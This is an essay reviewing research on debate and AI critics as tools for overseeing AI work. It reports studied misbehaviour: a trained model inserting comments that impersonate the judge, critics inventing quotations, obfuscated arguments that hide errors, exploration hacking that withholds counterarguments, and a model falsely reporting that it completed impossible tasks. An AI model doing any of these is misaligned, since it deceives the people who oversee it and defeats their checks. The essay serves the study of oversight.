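Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both sides of a debate about difficult mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.) As Alice, the model solved a problem, and as Bob, it criticized the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her solution, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to track progress.

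When Alice trained alone, she learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments that posed as the judge's own. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its scores kept rising while her solutions became less accurate. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

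That peak was 74.7%, against 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is small, and the 77.3% comes from a single training run. Holding the peak is probably more useful than the gain, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

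This worked only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case because the judge favored length, so the results couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think critics will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, but they concede that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

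The standard instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded because his reward depended on Alice losing. Human critics who are paid only for successful refutations have the same incentive, even if they are instructed to be honest.

When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began to make up quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply then kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and Alice's solutions more accurate. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies added nothing. One likely explanation is that their untrained critics seldom invented faults, so the proposer had little to correct. Replies may become more useful as critics gain more from winning.

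Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent project that trained debaters on an easier set of mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* explains that both can happen at once because a judge's scores only have to be informative on average to improve the solutions. That may be enough for training a model, but not for scoring arguments, where people will rely on the individual verdicts.

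Arcadia Alignment's experiment tested whether critics need to get better at winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model then estimated the chance that each solution was right. Selecting the highest-scoring solutions simulated training the author, and selecting the most damaging critiques simulated training the critic.

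On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on average, but it helped on five of the ten programming problems in the main test, apparently because the strongest critiques there included a numerical counterexample.

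One of these counterexamples contains a mistake. The problem asks how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point in a network. For three points in a line, starting from the middle, the answer is 5: one step to reach an end, then an average of four to reach the other end. The proposed formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and concluded that the formula matched by accident. The strong critique gave 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge gave the solution no chance of being right. The formula is wrong, but the strong critique's value of 4 is wrong too. The judge could answer only with a single word, so it could not write out the calculation.

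### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, for example whether anyone had safety concerns about mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

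Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. People can therefore learn something from a debate that they don't learn from one side alone. But the debate group's final accuracy was only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. That group also started below 50%, ten points behind the single-adviser group, so some of its gain may be a return to the average. The 507 judges were spread over five experiments, and the debate percentages are consistent with a group of only 92.

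The researchers also asked some judges about a related claim after the debate, to see whether a corrected belief would carry over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but their statistical test gives no evidence that the rise was more than chance. Accuracy rose more for group decisions, from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. The contrast in the paper's title calls for some caution, because these models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Even with its lower score, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were after they improved. As in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a judge that already does well has less to gain from a debate.

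Having several AI judges discuss the case didn't reliably help either. In panels of similar judges, judges that started in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which is a reason to mix judges if they will confer.

### Telling critics to be harsh

If too many wrong answers get through, one could tell the critic to be stricter. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SoundnessBench* with research proposals, which are closer to alignment research than code or puzzles are. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results. Twelve AI models then assessed whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. Each model gave detailed reasons before its verdict, so it acted as both critic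 and judge.

The standard instructions were for the model to give a structured assessment. The harsh ones were to reject a proposal unless the idea and the experimental design were clearly strong. The pass rates below are averages over the twelve models.

| Instructions | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | A pass multiplies the odds of soundness by | A rejection multiplies the odds of unsoundness by |
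|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Harsh | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Under the standard instructions, a pass meant very little but a rejection was fairly informative. Under the harsh instructions, the reverse was true. The models mostly rejected more of everything and did not get better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, since the gap between the two pass rates went from 17.8 points to 16.3. If half the proposals in a pool were sound, one that passed would have a 55% chance of being sound under the standard instructions and a 65% chance under the harsh ones.

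These rates would be nearly useless for measuring how much good work a team produces. Suppose two teams each write fifty proposals, of which thirty of the first team's and six of the second's are sound. Under the standard instructions, about 42 of the first team's proposals would pass and 38 of the second's. Under the harsh ones, about 15 and 11 would pass. The first team has done five times as much sound work, but only about four more of its proposals pass in each case.

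The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4 did best under the standard instructions, passing 75% of sound proposals and 35% of unsound ones, but when told to be harsh, it passed nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 responded much better to the harsh instructions. Its multiplier for a pass rose from 1.4 to 2.4, and it still passed two-thirds of the sound proposals. Kimi-Linear passed 85% of sound proposals and 86% of unsound ones under the standard instructions, so its approval carried no information. A scorer can't assume the same instructions will make two critics equally strict.

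Skeptical instructions can also lead a judge to report faults that don't exist. Elasky and colleagues originally told their judges to distrust the proposer's defense and to construct their own checks. In one case, the Qwen judge rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had approved, citing a bug that the line just above made impossible. When the researchers removed the skeptical passages, this judge's score without a critic rose by about 8 points, and the measured benefit of adding a critic fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The gpt-oss judge generally did worse without those passages, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

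"Sound" in SoundnessBench means that conference reviewers gave the paper a high average score for soundness, so the labels are opinions. The reviewers had read the full paper, including results that the models could not see. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals, one researcher per proposal, from the limited text that the models saw. By the researchers' labels, the models still passed 64.8% of unsound proposals under the standard instructions. Mistakes in the labels would make any critic look worse than it is, but Ho and colleagues also left out papers with middling scores, which would probably have been harder to classify. All twelve models are older than the best ones now available.

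### From programs to arguments

Elasky and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that their results extend to tasks without a clear answer. The most useful objections in their experiments gave the judge something small to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Some conceptual arguments also allow such objections. For example, a critic of the toy argument can describe a batch of mostly flawed plans, and the judge can do the arithmetic. But if an argument depends on how a future model would behave, the critic may have no case like this and be able to offer only a different prediction.

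False objections may also be harder to expose in conceptual arguments than in the puzzles. Critics wrongly objected to 1% to 3% of right answers on the puzzles, but to 4% to 16% on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that this is because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples, while a made-up account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge who isn't running it. Nobody can run a conceptual argument to check it, so it is probably more like code.

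Even the supposedly known answers were sometimes wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, judges had a false-positive rate of 90% with debate and 30% without. The team blamed faults in the benchmark. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. For January 1 to 10 that is ten days, but the test required nine. An AI-assisted review found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks, and the most common was ambiguous wording. Most arguments about AI safety are much less precise than programming problems, so critics will probably spend even more of their time there disputing what the author meant.

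The experiments on code, puzzles and mathematics also scored the final answer, but a conceptual argument has to be judged on its reasoning. In a trial debate on a mathematics problem, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic accept the crucial step of a solution without testing it. The final number was correct, so the critic would have been marked right against an answer key, and for this reason they left final-answer mathematics out of their main experiment. A critic that accepts crucial steps untested would be a poor guide to whether a conceptual argument is sound.

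When a question has no agreed answer, it is unclear what winning a debate measures. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had models debate moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. When the debaters took turns, the judge favored the second speaker. Models won more often when they defended positions they had consistently chosen beforehand, but another AI model that compared pairs of arguments directly rated the arguments against those positions as better. A survival score based on who won and one based on the quality of the objections could therefore favor opposite sides.

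Elasky and colleagues recommend using a small set of labeled examples to check that a critic outperforms the judge before anyone relies on the critic. Running tests provides the labels for programs, but for conceptual alignment arguments, someone would first have to find or make examples with known flaws.

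## Flaws that every critic misses

In the programming experiments, the best objections pointed to something small that the judge could check. In some flawed arguments, critics have nothing small and checkable to point to, even when everyone involved knows the conclusion is false.

### How debaters hid errors in physics problems

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems, including one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each debater split an answer into smaller claims. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters split again.

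The researchers changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a trick. For example, a debater could use a vague word early and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. One new rule let the opponent question a teammate of the debater who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, so the team had to settle the meaning in advance.

One trick still worked after every change. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these claims is wrong. It is the second if A is true, and the first otherwise. A critic who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack.

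The debater can split both claims again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a critic who picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters may know that it contains a mistake, but neither can feasibly find it.

An obfuscated argument about AI safety could be much shorter, because the field has many claims that nobody can settle. Suppose a critic has good reason to think a monitoring scheme will miss a deceptive model. The author claims that such a model will plan in text the monitor can read, and that if it does, the monitor will catch it. If the critic is right, at least one of these claims is false, but the critic may have no way of knowing which.

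### A number that is not prime

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing the two primes. A smaller number, 91, shows how this is possible. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

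Now a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. So the debater makes two claims: there is no prime factor below some number X, and there is none between X and the square root. The debater chooses X so that the smaller prime factor seems equally likely to be on either side.

The critic knows that one claim is false, but if it could reliably tell which one, it could factor the number, and that would take far too much computation. So the critic guesses, the debater splits the chosen range in two, and they continue. After 20 rounds, the chance that the critic is still in the right range is about one in a million.

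The critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, because the test shows that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works. Any step the judge checks in either argument will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably spot the dishonest argument in this example, because proving that the test works is much easier than searching for factors. They found no similar clue in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and complicated. Some had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single small claim to favor the honest side.

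If a judge accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere", critics can refute any long argument. The rubric from Cooper and colleagues gives this objection almost no credit, which discourages lazy critics but would also let an obfuscated argument survive every round. Checking every claim is feasible when there are 1,024, but 40 rounds of splitting each claim in two would produce about a trillion.

### Letting the critic be unsure

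In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, the critic no longer has to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits her argument into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability of each combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim into further subclaims, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

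Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice gains more the further off Bob is, but only if she correctly says whether his probability is too low or too high. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Nine out of ten subclaims are true, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" also gives an average of zero, so she can't gain from Bob's mistake about the false subclaim unless she can find it herself.

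In each round, the protocol also checks whether the probabilities Bob gives the subclaims fit the one he gave the claim above them. This protects an honest Alice. If Bob calls a true claim unlikely, he can either keep giving wrong probabilities until the human judge contradicts him or switch to accurate ones that don't fit his earlier answer. Rewards grow from round to round, so what Alice gains at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

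Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on Alice's reward in a debate of *d* rounds. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where ρ measures stability (explained below). If she answers only a share *s* of the questions correctly, some strategy for Bob can hold her average reward to about *s*/ρᵈ⁺¹, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Training that maximizes her reward should therefore push her toward correct answers.

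The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him requires the right answers, so nobody can run it. The computation he needs also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, with one factor rising from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. Because the guarantee covers only averages over many questions, it can't certify any particular argument.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) assumes that the two players, Alice and Bob, have similar abilities. Irving explained in the comments that if Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Human critics of a very capable AI author would be in Bob's position.

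The main theorem in an earlier preprint on the protocol was wrong because of how it defined stability. The three original authors missed the error, and three other people, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it.

### Why chains of reasoning are unstable

Suppose Alice is honest, all ten of her subclaims are true, and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can again answer that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. He is off by only 0.1 on each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the dishonest one, so it rejects both arguments.

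Stability rules out such cases. An argument is ρ-stable if the estimate for its conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε whenever the estimate for each subclaim is off by at most ε, however those errors combine.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Largest error in the conclusion if each estimate is off by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of three true pieces of evidence | 1.5 | 7.5 points |
| A majority of studies, when two-thirds support it | 4 | 20 points |
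| All of four conditions | 4 | 20 points |
| All of twenty steps | 20 | 100 points |

The studies example comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the other rows follow from their definition. The value of ρ stays at about 4 regardless of the number of studies, but it rises with each step in a chain of reasoning.

In conceptual alignment arguments, claims often rest on other claims. After several repairs, the toy argument about the two reviewers needed four conditions, and each of those needs its own support. If every claim depended on four others, through five levels, there would be 4⁵, or 1,024, claims at the bottom. It would then take roughly 1,000 debates for the rewards to separate an honest Alice from a dishonest one. A critic picking claims at random would need about as many tries to find one mistake.

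In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, and that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She was discussing the earlier definition, but long chains also do badly under the corrected one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many imprecise claims all being right. That seems reasonable, and such an argument should probably get the verdict "unanswered" rather than have its conclusion treated as false. They also suggest that software could check mathematical claims while debate handles imprecise ones. Many alignment arguments fall between the two, because their steps depend on one another as in a proof but are as uncertain as empirical evidence.

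It isn't clear how often obfuscated arguments would come up in practice. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments could plausibly have avoided the problem by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Irving said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play the game on questions about long passages. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's play hardly changed, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claim above them. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and the debates were shallow, so the failure is weak evidence about stronger models. They also didn't measure obfuscation.

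### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. The developer would have to show that training had taught the agent to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the agent would stay as accurate once in use, and that the setting could tolerate its remaining mistakes.

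Buhl and colleagues say current techniques can't make this a strong argument. They left the box for evidence of stability blank. They also don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might hide a good counterargument by never using it. In a critique round, an AI critic that held back an objection would look the same as one that had found none.

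Another gap is that human judges may be systematically wrong, and testing them on mathematics might not show how well they judge other questions.

Splitting an argument into subclaims can also hide a mistake. Suppose that in one subclaim a "safe" plan means one with no dangerous errors, and in another it means one that both reviewers approved. Each subclaim may be true under its own definition, so a judge who sees only one will find nothing wrong, though a careful reader of the whole argument might notice the inconsistency. A debater could also expose it if the rules allowed questions about the opponent's earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate has no such rule.

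Buhl and colleagues propose running several debates on each of the agent's finished research papers and using a paper only if it passes all of them. Repeating the debate would catch mistakes that the checker misses by chance, but not those it misses every time.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

Critics can also miss a flaw because they share a blind spot. Unlike an obfuscated flaw, this kind may be obvious to someone with different knowledge.

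Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more errors that reviewers miss, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that developers train models to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a model's drafts contain 80 arithmetic slips, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 20 mistakes about starting rates, of which they catch 20%. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 4 slips and 16 starting-rate mistakes remain. The total falls from 100 to 20, but the share that reviewers catch also falls, from 80% to 35%.

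In this invented example, the research has still improved, because reviewers miss 13 mistakes instead of 20. But a scorer who kept assuming an 80% detection rate would trust the work that passed review far too much. And if the model produced five times as much research, reviewers would miss 65 mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry about volume for this reason, and because reviewers with more to read may rush.

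AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could work out from the name what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Other errors appear only when someone combines several results. Ten papers might each give good evidence that a model is safe, but they might all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were would be about one in ten million. If the only risk is that the shared theory is wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is still 20%. Critics who attack the papers one at a time might never notice that they could all be wrong for the same reason.

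Eventually, AI systems may also make arguments that rely on concepts people can't follow. Human critics would then have little to say except that they didn't understand the argument.

Bowkis and colleagues give these as reasons to expect trouble but provide little direct measurement. They cite a finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. This shows that models make errors, but not that reviewers miss them, and Bowkis and colleagues say many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Human researchers also share assumptions and biases, so how much models differ from them in this respect is an open question.

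### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Using critics from several developers helps only if their models make different mistakes. In 2025, Goel and colleagues proposed a measure of similarity that doesn't treat two models as alike just because both are usually right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure with the same aim, counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Such agreement was substantially more common for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. If that pattern continues, better AI critics will also make more similar mistakes.

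*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. With errors this correlated, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

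The 98.4% figure may matter more for critique than the vote does, because a single successful objection is enough to refute an argument. A mixed panel would nearly always have included a model with the right answer. The judge would still have to recognize that answer when most of the panel disagreed, so mixing critics should help most when objections are easy to check. The figure is probably too optimistic for arguments, because a model is more likely to guess the right option than to explain a subtle flaw by luck.

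The 87% also doesn't prove that the models share a blind spot, because people might fall for the same tempting option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to account for tempting options. Each model answers hard science questions five times. The researchers then compare how often two models give the same wrong answer with the rate expected from the other models' wrong answers to that question. Agreement above that rate suggests that a tempting option isn't the only reason the two models agree.

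In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors always rose and fell together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters.

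| Panel | Correlation of 0.77 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 forecasters | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 forecasters | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 forecasters | 1.3 | 4.8 |

By this estimate, a hundred such models would be hardly better than three. If one equally accurate person joined the three models instead, had a correlation of 0.2 with each, and got half the weight, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters.

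The real gap between people and models may be smaller. The human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions, and any group's errors are correlated when an event surprises everyone. GPT-4o is also an old model. None of these studies tested whether a panel of people and different models finds more flaws in arguments.

The debate experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* don't settle whether there are flaws that every critic misses, because Elasky and colleagues took each critic and judge from the same developer. A commenter pointed out that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge, and the researchers planned to test critics and judges from different developers.

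For now, it seems sensible to choose critics who each know something the others don't. Cryptography offers an example of what can happen when that knowledge is missing.

### The encryption scheme SIKE

In late 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepted 69 designs into a public competition for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers. One was SIKE, an encryption scheme based on a 2011 design. Its security depended on how hard it is to find a secret mathematical route between two elliptic curves. Experts attacked the designs for three rounds, and in July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth.

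About a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key for the version of SIKE with the smallest keys in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack also worked on the versions with larger keys.

The attack on SIKE relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. For two people to agree on a key, SIKE had to reveal where the secret route sent certain points on a curve, and Kani's theorem made it possible to recover the route from those points. Cryptographers already had some suspicions about them. In 2017, Christophe Petit used them to attack some variants of the 2011 design, though not the version in SIKE. Critics therefore knew roughly where to look, but missed a tool that was older than the scheme. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, said afterwards that cryptographers don't understand much of the deep mathematics that is already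 in print.

Other schemes have lasted much longer. When SIKE was broken, a scheme that Robert McEliece published in 1978 had survived for 44 years, although it needed larger keys than he first proposed. The cipher AES, which won an earlier NIST competition in 2000, had been under public attack for more than two decades. The best published attack on its full 128-bit version was only about four times faster than trying every key. SIKE was younger, and fewer people understood its mathematics.

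Cryptographers still trust public attack, partly because secrecy has a worse record. The maker of the Mifare Classic, a chip card used in many transit systems, kept its cipher secret. Researchers worked out the design from the chip in 2007 and 2008 and soon broke it. In the NIST competition, by contrast, researchers broke SIKE before it could become a standard. NIST had never made it a finalist and had kept it in the competition for further study.

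A break in an encryption scheme is also easier to verify than a flaw in a conceptual alignment argument. Castryck and Decru published a program that recovered keys, so anyone could run it and see that SIKE was broken. Someone who finds a hidden flaw in an alignment argument has to convince a judge, who may have the same blind spot as the critics who missed it.

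## How unequal critic effort biases comparisons of AI-assisted and human work

If the NIST competition had ended after two years, SIKE would have counted as a survivor. Critics usually spend hours, not years, attacking a conceptual argument, and they spend many more hours on some arguments than on others. An argument they spend less time on is more likely to survive, whoever wrote it. A comparison between AI-assisted and human work can therefore be wrong even if every critic is competent and every ruling is fair.

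### Two equal piles

Suppose two teams each submit a set of arguments, and 60% of each set is sound. Critics find the flaw in a flawed argument at a constant rate of 0.25 per hour, so the chance that they have not found it after *t* hours is exp(−0.25*t*). They never refute a sound argument.

| Hours of attack per argument | Flawed arguments refuted | All arguments that survive | Survivors that are sound |
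|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 84% | 71% |
| 8 | 86% | 65% | 92% |

The team whose arguments got two hours of attack each scores 19 points higher, although the two piles are equally good. But an argument that survived eight hours is safer to rely on, because 92% of those survivors are sound. Unequal effort can also hide a large difference in quality. A pile that was only 12% sound would score 65% after two hours of attack per argument, the same as a pile that was 60% sound and got eight hours.

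Real critics sometimes refute sound arguments. If they do so at a rate of 0.02 per hour, the two scores become 82% and 57%, and the gap widens to 25 points. The share of survivors that are sound barely changes, at 70% and 90%, but eight hours of critique also eliminates 15% of the sound arguments. In the worst case, where critics refute sound and flawed arguments equally fast, the extra six hours do nothing but cut the survival rate from 61% to 14%.

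### The nearest comparison so far

No published study seems to have compared AI-assisted and human alignment work by how much of it survives critique. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closest, but it compared them by benchmark scores. Teams of five AI agents looked for training methods to reduce failures such as deception in small language models. After each attempt, the agents saw the score and tried again. For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and they needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so.

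The researchers submitted about four ideas per failure and could not revise them after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Luck doesn't explain all of the AI methods' gains, though, because they also beat the untrained models on benchmarks that the agents had never seen.

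Most of the evidence on why some work receives weaker criticism comes from scientific peer review, where reviewers act as both critics and judges.

### More arguments than critics can cover

In the earlier example, the team wrote ten arguments without AI and fifty with it, and six in each set were sound. Suppose critics spend 80 hours on each set and find flaws at the same rate as above. The ten arguments get eight hours each, and between six and seven survive. The fifty get 1.6 hours each, and about 35 survive. Anyone counting survivors would conclude that AI had helped the team write five times as many sound arguments.

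Giving all fifty arguments eight hours each would take 400 hours of critics' time. About twelve would still survive, because there are more flawed arguments for critics to miss. Writing more arguments therefore favors the AI-assisted side, most of all when each side gets the same total hours. If both sides' arguments go into one queue and critics divide their time evenly, each argument gets less scrutiny and the survival rates are comparable again, but counting survivors still makes the side that wrote more look better than it is.

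Volume can grow very fast. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) report in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. They estimate that reviewing the 2026 papers took experts 184,000 hours, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review.

It is less clear that each paper now gets a weaker critique. In 2014 NeurIPS sent a sample of its papers to two separate committees, and it repeated the experiment in 2021. In each experiment, roughly one in two papers that got past one committee failed with the other. Reviewing was evidently very noisy before the recent surge, but it didn't get noisier between those years. AAAI, another AI conference, received about twice as many papers for 2026 as for 2025, and it nearly tripled its committee. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted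 Peer Review at Scale*, warn that such recruiting may bring in less experienced reviewers. If so, reviewers could spend as many hours on each paper as before and still critique it less well.

Critics might also respond to a flood of work by doing less. In the economic model of *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to contribute more to science. The model predicts that once AI passes a certain level, the total time they offer stays flat or falls, even if editors use it as well as possible.

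### Length and polish

If a text takes four times as long to work through, a critic will find in eight hours only what they would otherwise have found in two. Padding an argument to four times its length could therefore raise its side's score from 65% to 84% in the example of the two piles.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to ICLR. The AI papers were shorter, with shorter sentences and paragraphs, but used a more varied vocabulary and harder words. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, which may have left it with less to report. Forum users, by contrast, complain that AI-written posts are too long, so length could favor either side, depending on the type of writing.

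AI-assisted work has a more consistent advantage in polish. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates. Raters generally gave the model higher scores for clarity, confidence and formality, but not for most measures of substance. It won 51.2% of the debates, so sounding better gave it little or no advantage in winning them.

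Polish may still discourage people from looking for problems. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts for a mock conference. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they changed the AI-written ones less and found them more readable. But editing an abstract differs from attacking an argument, and the AI-written abstracts may have needed fewer changes. None of these experiments measured how much longer a critic takes to find a flaw in a fluent text than in a clumsy one.

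### Labels and names

Critics may be suspicious of an argument they know AI helped write, which favors the human side. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how authorship labels affect judgments of literary style. A human label raised people's preference for a text by 13.7 percentage points and AI evaluators' preference by 34.3. Hazra and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators favored texts labeled as human-written over identical ones labeled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false. In the mock conference, reviewers saw no labels, and the source of an abstract did not affect whether they accepted it.

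Reviewers who aren't told which papers had AI assistance may still guess. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had AI assistance. Among weak papers, human reviewers scored the AI-assisted ones about a point lower than the others on a scale of 1 to 10. They showed no such penalty among strong papers. The penalty might reflect suspicion of AI use. But the study sorted papers by quality using only one extra review of each, so the weak AI-assisted papers may also have been worse than the other weak papers.

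Critics may go easier on well-known authors. According to *Prestige over merit* (2025), signs of an author's identity, such as a prestigious institution, can sway human reviewers. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) lists findings that AI reviewers also favor elite institutions and famous authors, though some of the effects are small. This deference favors human work only if the famous authors work without AI, since an AI-written argument signed by a well-known researcher gets the same gentle treatment. Removing names may not be enough in a field as small as AI safety, where critics can often guess who wrote something.

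All these studies measured ratings or preferences. Nobody seems to have tested whether a label changes how long critics search or how many real flaws they find. A suspicious critic might search harder or dismiss the argument without searching.

### Critics that cost a dollar

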